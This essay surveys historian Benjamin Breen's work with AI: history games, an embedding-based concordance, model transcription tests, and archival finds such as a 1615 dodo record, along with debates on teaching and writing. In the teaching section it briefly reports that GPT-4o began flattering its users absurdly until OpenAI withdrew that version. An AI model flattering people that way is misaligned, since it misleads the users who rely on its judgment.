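Breen said much the same to Postrel for her 2024 article. Google's Gemini model had recently generated images of African Vikings and Asian women in Nazi uniform, and he said the company "obviously didn't consult historians". He thought historians were well suited to AI because they were used to being "radically skeptical about the source text". He also thought his students were already more sophisticated about AI than some famous people on Twitter.

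Postrel reported that language models still couldn't decipher old handwriting, but that changed within months. By January 2025, when Breen published *The leading AI models are now good historians*, they could transcribe sixteenth-century Italian cursive. He had delayed the post partly because he was dismayed at how students were using ChatGPT. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026), he wrote that things had "changed significantly since 2024-25".

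Meanwhile, Breen had begun to write about the history of AI and of older machines. In February 2025 he compared the 2020s with the 1890s using the Kinetoscope, a cabinet in which one person at a time watched a short film through a peephole. *When Jorge Luis Borges met one of the founders of AI* (2025), published that April, is about a conversation between the Argentine writer and Herbert Simon, who had helped write one of the first AI programs. Breen introduced the post by saying he had become a historian partly for the joy of finding moments that are "foreign, yet also oddly familiar". In the summer of 2026, according to Reletter's *Res Obscura*, he published a post on the Paige Compositor, the typesetting machine that he says ruined Mark Twain's life.

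### Newton's tea and Darwin's island

In the fall of 2024 Breen started making games with their own software, although he was not a programmer and relied on AI to write the code. He describes the first two in *AI makes the humanities more important, but also a lot weirder*, from May 2025. In the first, the player is Maria de Lima, a partly fictional apothecary in 1680s Mexico City who has a hidden past and can get into trouble with the Inquisition. Students have to read real recipes from the period and use them to treat patients modeled on historical people.

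The recipes kept the medicine close to the sources, but they did nothing to control the plot. In one game Breen, as Maria, became a ship's surgeon, sailed to England and met Isaac Newton in London. Newton was famously quarrelsome and reclusive, yet he was delighted to have her in for tea. (In the 1680s he lived in Cambridge.)

Breen's second game, *Young Darwin*, from early 2025, gives the player far fewer places to go. The player is Charles Darwin in 1835, collecting finches and other specimens on one of the Galápagos Islands. Breen took the locations from landscapes Darwin describes in *The Voyage of the Beagle*, and the animals from Darwin's writings. The software tracks the player's location, so the model has to describe what belongs there, and the player can't easily leave the island. Breen found the game more stable than the first.

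A map cannot prevent every error, however. A language model is trained on a great deal of later biology and could easily give the young Darwin ideas he had not yet had. For example, Darwin did not understand the importance of his finches while he was on the islands. The ornithologist John Gould sorted them into separate species in London in 1837. Breen wanted students to read Darwin before playing, and planned to combine the game with class discussion and an in-class essay, where they could catch such mistakes. The game also logs what players do so that he can eventually grade it.

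Breen thought teachers should make such tools themselves, for the classes they teach, or companies would sell them worse ones. In January 2025, he and two Santa Cruz colleagues, the linguist Pranav Anand and the literature scholar Zac Zimmer, won a grant from the National Endowment for the Humanities based on this idea. It was separate from his individual award of 2021. The Trump administration cancelled the joint grant in April, as part of the cuts associated with its Department of Government Efficiency. The three continued the work, and Breen asked readers who might want to replace the money to email him.

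By February 2026, Breen had a more ambitious program, the Universal History Simulator. It places the player in a random time and place, or in one the player requests, such as "1930s Istanbul bike mechanic". Pixel art accompanies the text. The program gives the model primary sources and historical context, which Breen describes as "at least somewhat accurate". He has used it in class but calls it imperfect. Because it covers all of history, nobody can check it as thoroughly as Breen could check *Young Darwin*, whose single island he could compare with one book.

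In another game, *MKULTRA*, he made use of the model's tendency to wander. He drew on documents about George Hunter White that he had gathered for *Tripping on Utopia*. White used CIA money to give LSD to unwitting people. The player is a randomly generated resident of 1950s San Francisco. As the drug takes effect, a "trippiness" meter rises, the text becomes more surreal and the screen starts to break down. Strange inventions suit a hallucinating character, but a player who doesn't know the documents may find it hard to tell what White really did from what was made up.

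Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, writes the code for these later projects, and Google's Gemini models supply the narration and dialogue. Breen says Gemini's scenes read like bad historical fiction. He has loved making the games, but he also feels some shame about it, as if he were admitting to a taste for junk food or gambling. This is because building a game could feel more productive than writing. He enjoyed researching and writing *Tripping on Utopia* more than making any of the games.

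### The Premodern Concordance

Breen considers the Premodern Concordance his most promising use of language models for research. He is developing it with the historian Mackenzie Cooley, and in February 2026 he was looking for a grant to expand it. It links related concepts across old medical and scientific texts in different languages, using an embedding model, which converts text into a list of numbers. The model is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists, so software can suggest matches between passages even if they share no words. Breen further trained an existing model for premodern texts.

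A user who clicks on *piedra Bezaar*, for example, sees a page on bezoar stones that tracks mentions of them in Portuguese, Spanish, Italian, French and English. The model is less likely to invent things here than in the games, because the matches lead to passages in real books. But it can still link things that don't belong together or miss real connections.

Bezoars are a fairly easy example because their name is similar in all five languages, and an ordinary search with a few different spellings would find many references to them. Cannabis would be harder because the tool would have to connect it with Hooke's "bangue". A historian counting references to bezoars would also need to distinguish the stones from Semedo's *bezoartico*, which shares their name.

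## What does he say AI does to historical research, teaching and writing?

Breen thinks language models have become very good at finding and reading sources, and that they are badly damaging undergraduate education. Since 2025 he has raised his estimate of what they can do for research. But he still doubts their judgment about what is worth researching, and he won't let them write for him.

### Three tests from January 2025

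In January 2025, on *Res Obscura*, Breen reported three tests of the leading models. The first used the inscription on a world map by Urbano Monte, a sixteenth-century Milanese gentleman. OpenAI's GPT-4o transcribed the cursive with about half a dozen small errors, mostly modernized spellings, that didn't change the meaning. It also drew up a reading list that included a useful tip. A year earlier, Breen says, ChatGPT would have invented some of the books or recommended terrible ones.

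For the second test, Breen gave o1, then OpenAI's best model for reasoning, a page from a book of medical recipes written in Mexico in the 1770s, without saying what it was. o1 pointed out a small object on the chest of a man in the drawing and guessed that it was a heart or a medallion. Breen suspects the man is a physician holding a medicine chest, so the guess was probably wrong. But Breen had never noticed the object, even though he had photographed the page himself.

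o1 made worse mistakes with the words. The author declines to give a "physical" explanation of symptoms, and o1 made this "poetic", which Breen caught. It also began a list of fevers with *trabajadillos*, which is not a disease, and translated it as "the worst cases". The manuscript very probably has *tabardillos*, a common colonial word for typhus. Breen mentions "a few errors" but does not list this one. It matters more than a modernized spelling, because a historian searching the transcription for typhus would miss the page.

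The third test was about interpretation. Breen pasted in notes for his book on William James, with quotations in which James discusses Francis Galton, and asked o1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 for new lines of research. Claude dwelt on its own possible flaws, while o1 suggested archival work. When Breen pressed o1 for bolder ideas, it produced eight. In one, James treats consciousness as an "anti-panopticon", an interior that no statistician can see into. (The panopticon was a design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell, and the philosopher Michel Foucault made it a symbol of modern surveillance.)

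Breen found this almost depressingly good, and close to his own thinking at the time. On reflection, he decided it was also very much what a first-year doctoral student would say. He concluded that the models converge on the median view of a subject, and that a model better than any living historian was probably decades away. Dan Cohen, a historian who has tried AI on the *Boston Globe*'s photo archive, took up Breen's comparison with first-year doctoral students.

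Some critics assumed that Breen had asked the models to answer from memory, which is unreliable for historical facts. Willison (2025), in *The leading AI models are now very good historians*, answered that Breen had supplied the source documents each time. This is a good defense of the transcriptions, but not of everything Breen praised. The list of modern books about maps, for example, could not have come from Monte's map. o1 also had to rely on memory about handwriting and dress to date the Mexican page, and its suggested date, the late seventeenth or early eighteenth century, was at least fifty years too early.

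### Problems with checkable answers

By September 2026 Breen was asking models to solve historical problems as well as read documents. His essay calling on AI labs to fund historical research describes which problems suit the models. Experts should already have identified the problem, and the sources should be online. It helps if the work involves many languages, advanced mathematics, custom software or long searches through data. Most importantly, somebody must be able to prove a proposed answer right or wrong. He thinks this condition largely explains why AI has advanced so much further in mathematics than in the humanities.

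Few historical problems qualify. Breen lists breaking codes, tracing texts through translations, and connecting findings that specialists in small fields have published separately. For example, he used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to identify a French alchemical passage that Isaac Newton had freely translated into Latin. Apparently nobody had identified it before. Anyone who reads both languages can check the match by comparing the passages.

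His experiment with the Elizabethan occultist John Dee is harder to check. Dee took down *Liber Loagaeth*, a book in an "angelic" language, with the help of Edward Kelley, who claimed to receive it from angels. According to Astra's analysis, the book is almost entirely nonsense syllables, and Kelley started repeating himself more after a particular date. Breen finds this convincing because Kelley was "pretty clearly a charlatan". The analysis is probably right, but failing to find a code does not prove that there isn't one, whereas solving a code produces readable text that proves the solution.

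Sometimes it is easy to check an answer but hard to check how it was found. Astra also broke a German Enigma message from July 1941 that earlier attempts had failed to decipher. It seems to have found an announcement by Frode Weierud, a researcher of historical ciphers, about related messages in the German federal archives. Weierud could confirm that Astra's file references were correct, but he could not tell whether it had reached the archives' digitized collections or found the files somewhere else.

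Breen wants labs and funding agencies to pair groups of historians with the most capable AI models available. He expects many advances, some of them "quite meaningful", and says this would not have been true a year earlier. He has a financial interest in the proposal, since he lost one grant and went looking for another. The larger problem is that his criteria favor subjects with good digital archives and definite answers, so a lab that followed them would fund a lot of codebreaking and very little work on questions such as why Europeans came to fear opium.

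### A dodo in the company archive

A week later, on October 1, Breen published a worked example that began with a question from his own research. He wanted new evidence about the dodo for a chapter in his planned book on extinctions.

Next he chose GLOBALISE, a free archive of the Dutch East India Company's records. He downloaded the text and ran it through an embedding model, as he had for the Premodern Concordance, so that he could find passages about sailors catching large flightless birds, however the writer spelled "dodo".

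He then had Anthropic's Opus 5.5 read and rank the candidate passages. Opus can work as an agent, carrying out a long task by itself, and it can start dozens of copies of itself to read in several languages at once. The agents also checked the scholarship to see where earlier dodo records had turned up, and ran further searches of their own. Finally, Breen read the best passages. If they had not helped, he would have changed the search terms or tried another archive.

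Specialists already knew most of what Opus found. The exception was the log of the *Wapen van Amsterdam*, a merchant ship that stopped at Mauritius for water and food in April 1615. The writer, probably Captain Isbrant Cornelisz van Petten, recorded that the crew "caught many tortoises, dodos", geese and parrots. Breen searched the specialist literature and found no other record of dodos between 1611 and 1616. He called the result publishable but not earth-shattering, and asked readers who knew early modern Dutch to correct the transcription.

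The same search also found a mention of *velthoenderen*, "field-hens", in an account from 1638. Specialists think the Dutch used this word for the red rail, another extinct bird of Mauritius. A French scholar translated it as "partridges" in 1890, which is apparently why nobody noticed. This identification is less certain than that of the dodo, since it assumes the writer used the word in the same way, but it is a better example of what multilingual reading can add.

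The log shows that sailors were still catching dodos in 1615, but not how many were left or what finally killed them off. Breen blames overhunting, while many specialists give more weight to the rats, pigs and other animals that ships brought to the island. The attribution to the captain is also tentative, but *Kihalt madarak vadászatának nyomait találta meg a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a report in the Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor four days later, left out Breen's "probably".

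A similar search system has also worked for Waites (2026), a software engineer who was inspired by Breen's post and describes building it in *I Pointed AI at 400 Years of Historical Archives*. Before he trusted it to report that something was missing, he checked that it could find things he knew were there, including Breen's dodo and the 1815 eruption of Tambora. It did, and it also found a newspaper report of a stone that fell from the sky in India in 1812.

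A test with known events reduces the risk of missing things but does not remove it. In *The Machine's Silences*, Sanjurjo (2026) describes spending part of almost every working day for a year reading Havana prison registers with an AI model. He finds the model mostly accurate, but its typical mistake is to leave something out, such as a second offense or the line recording a prisoner's death. A historian who checks the output against the page will catch anything the model invented, but has to search the page for what it omitted. Omissions hardly matter to someone who wants one new dodo record, but they would matter a great deal to someone counting the records to work out when the bird became rare.

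Before the dodo search, the historian Jason Heppler argued that AI could not produce new knowledge at all. He was wrong if a new fact about 1615 counts as knowledge. But in *Generative AI and the Work of History*, Heppler (2025) focused mainly on new ways of thinking about sources, such as asking why a network of letter-writers includes no women, and the ship's log does not show that AI can produce those.

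### Who chooses the question?

In November 2026 Breen took a position fairly close to Heppler's. Writing about his Oxford tutor, Allan Chapman, he granted that models were getting good at "brute force" archival research. But he thought they were still stuck in an averaged-out, clichéd perspective and lacked the research taste to pick good questions and sources. He therefore expected eccentric historians to become more valuable. He also said any view on the subject was provisional.

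Two weeks later the Canadian historian Mark Humphries published a result that counts against part of this, though he was not replying to Breen. Yale's Beinecke Library owns an anonymous sketchbook of an 1808 journey from Montreal to Fort William, a fur-trading post on Lake Superior. Humphries had spent many hours trying to work out who drew it. *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model named the artist in 22 minutes. The model also found a reference to a little-known document in a paper archive and correctly predicted that the document would confirm the answer. *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (Radar Digital, 2026) describes the document as a 162-page diary.

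Humphries thought it unlikely that a human could have done the same. He then heard from Abe Zettek, the curator at Fort William Historical Park, who had identified the artist as Chabot two years earlier with a colleague, Shawn Patterson, while preparing a museum exhibit. Zettek had later found the diary too. They had not put any of this online. In *The Implications of Fast History*, Humphries (2026) credits them and argues that their work strengthens his case, because it shows that Astra had done the sort of thing professional historians do, only much faster. He is right, but their work also refutes his suggestion that a human was unlikely to have done it.

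Who chose the questions and who chose the sources both matter for Breen's claim. Humphries chose the question, because the sketchbook had intrigued him for years. Astra chose the sources and identified an unexamined diary as the one that would settle the matter, which looks like taste in sources. The evidence that a model has taste in questions is weaker. Waites had an AI research assistant propose thirteen historical problems, ranked by criteria much like Breen's, so a model can evidently list questions that it might answer. But Waites still decided which leads to follow and when to give up. Nobody in these examples let the model decide what would be interesting.

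If the trouble with models is that they average their training texts, one remedy is to train them on different texts. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (Breen, 2026) discusses Talkie-1930, a language model trained only on texts from 1930 or earlier. Breen tested it before its release in April and met two members of the team, Nick Levine and Alec Radford. He was not paid, and the project is a nonprofit.

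Talkie's answers do not reliably reflect 1930. When Breen asked 100 copies of it what year it was, the median answer was around 1860. One answer to a question about the US president was Mr. Buchanan, with Mr. Lincoln expected to succeed him. The developers used etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides to train it to converse, and Breen thinks these made it sound more Victorian.

He rejects using such a model to "chat with Abraham Lincoln". Lincoln's published words do not reveal his private thoughts about emancipation or his experience of depression, so the model would produce historical fiction. Breen would rather explore what historians call "mental furniture", the assumptions and authorities that shaped what people could think. For example, someone could train a historical model further on the works of Athanasius Kircher, a seventeenth-century Jesuit polymath. A historian could then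 ask it about volcanoes or the Tower of Babel and see which authorities it cited.

This is a better use, but Talkie would be a poor starting point for it. Breen found that the model handles English from before the eighteenth century poorly, and Kircher wrote mostly in Latin. A Kircher model built on it might well reason like a Victorian clergyman. The historian would have to check every interesting answer against Kircher's books. Breen would presumably insist on this, since he says these models can't replace the sources.

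### Effort in the classroom

Breen is gloomier about teaching. In May 2025, again on *Res Obscura*, he argued that AI makes humanistic skills more valuable but harder to teach. One example of their value was GPT-4o, which had recently begun to flatter its users absurdly. OpenAI first tried to fix it with a plain-English instruction, so engineers now had to think about tone and rhetoric. This example is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI withdrew that version of the model within days. His stronger example is that historians who can't program can now build their own research and teaching tools, as he had done with his games.

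But chatbots have made effort optional in higher education, and Breen thinks effort was "the whole point of it". Students who never get stuck on an essay miss the pleasure of working through the difficulty. He also worries that the gap between students will widen. He read a piece in the *New Yorker* by the historian D. Graham Burnett, whose Princeton students had produced remarkable conversations with ChatGPT about the nature of attention. Breen doubted that a class at an underfunded public high school would get as much out of the assignment. This concern was one reason he wanted teachers to build their own AI tools.

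In *History is a human craft*, Dave Hitchcock (2026), another historian, describes AI as an offer to do something for you, and thinks historians should usually decline it in the classroom. He argues that in history the work is a large part of the thinking, so a student who lets a model choose what belongs in an account of the past misses the part that teaches something. He does not mention Breen.

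Both men would object to an essay written by ChatGPT, so they disagree about exercises like *Young Darwin*. The game preserves most of the effort Hitchcock cares about, because students read before it and write an essay after it, but the model still determines what they see. Hitchcock also fears that companies such as OpenAI will gain control over how people tell history. Teachers who build their own games don't avoid this problem, since Breen's recent simulations depend on Google's models.

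Students are also badly placed to notice when a model goes wrong. Waddington (2026), in *The Presence of Absence*, asked ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book published in Germany in 1938. It gave the wrong author, then led her to a real mention of the book in Goebbels's diary. A later session produced the false claim that Goebbels had never mentioned the book, and a third linked to a neo-Nazi edition without any warning. She caught these problems because she already knew the material. Breen's rule that students read the sources first is a sensible response, but it only helps them catch errors about material in the reading.

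### Writing without AI

Breen's February 2026 essay considers what happens to people who hand over work they are good at to AI. He discusses the term "cognitive debt", which researchers at MIT coined for the mental downsides of relying on ChatGPT to write essays. Programmers now use it for losing track of what is in their own software. Breen had "barely written a line" of code for his projects himself, but he felt he had learned something real about how software fits together. He did not expect to learn anything comparable from having AI write for him.

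He says he has never used AI to write *Res Obscura* and never will, because "the work is, itself, the point". He had about fifty ideas in his drafts folder and could have told Claude Code to turn them into a year of newsletters. The promise applies only to his own prose, and his dodo post links to a dossier in which Opus 5.5 wrote up its own search.

Breen argues that a writer thinks alone and then tests the result on a public, whereas a chatbot makes something for one person. He calls this combination of solitary work and shared reading the true "negative space around AI", the part that it can't reach. He had been looking for that space since at least November 2025, when he used a similar phrase in the subtitle of another post. His argument doesn't depend on AI writing badly. He thinks the newest Anthropic models write quite well, and he had just seen an essay about AI and office work, much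 of it evidently AI-written, reach 84 million views. That essay is an awkward example for his argument, because it had an enormous public and Breen was among the people who argued with it.

He expects AI to take over much of the lower end of commercial writing, such as pulp novels and clickbait history, and is unsure about the rest. He is more confident about historians and teachers, who he thinks will be fine for the next couple of decades because they teach in person, work in a regulated profession, and read things that nobody has digitized. To find out who had called Margaret Mead on a certain day in 1954, for example, he had to go through her secretary's notes. He was still teaching with a blackboard and chalk in early 2026, though he can imagine robot teachers by 2100.

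This is a good argument that the work will survive, but a weaker one that as many people will be paid to do it. A university could keep its seminars and still hire fewer historians, particularly if students lose interest in assignments that a chatbot can do. Digitization is also weakening one of his arguments. The ship's log is a paper document in The Hague, but he found the dodo in it by searching a digital copy.
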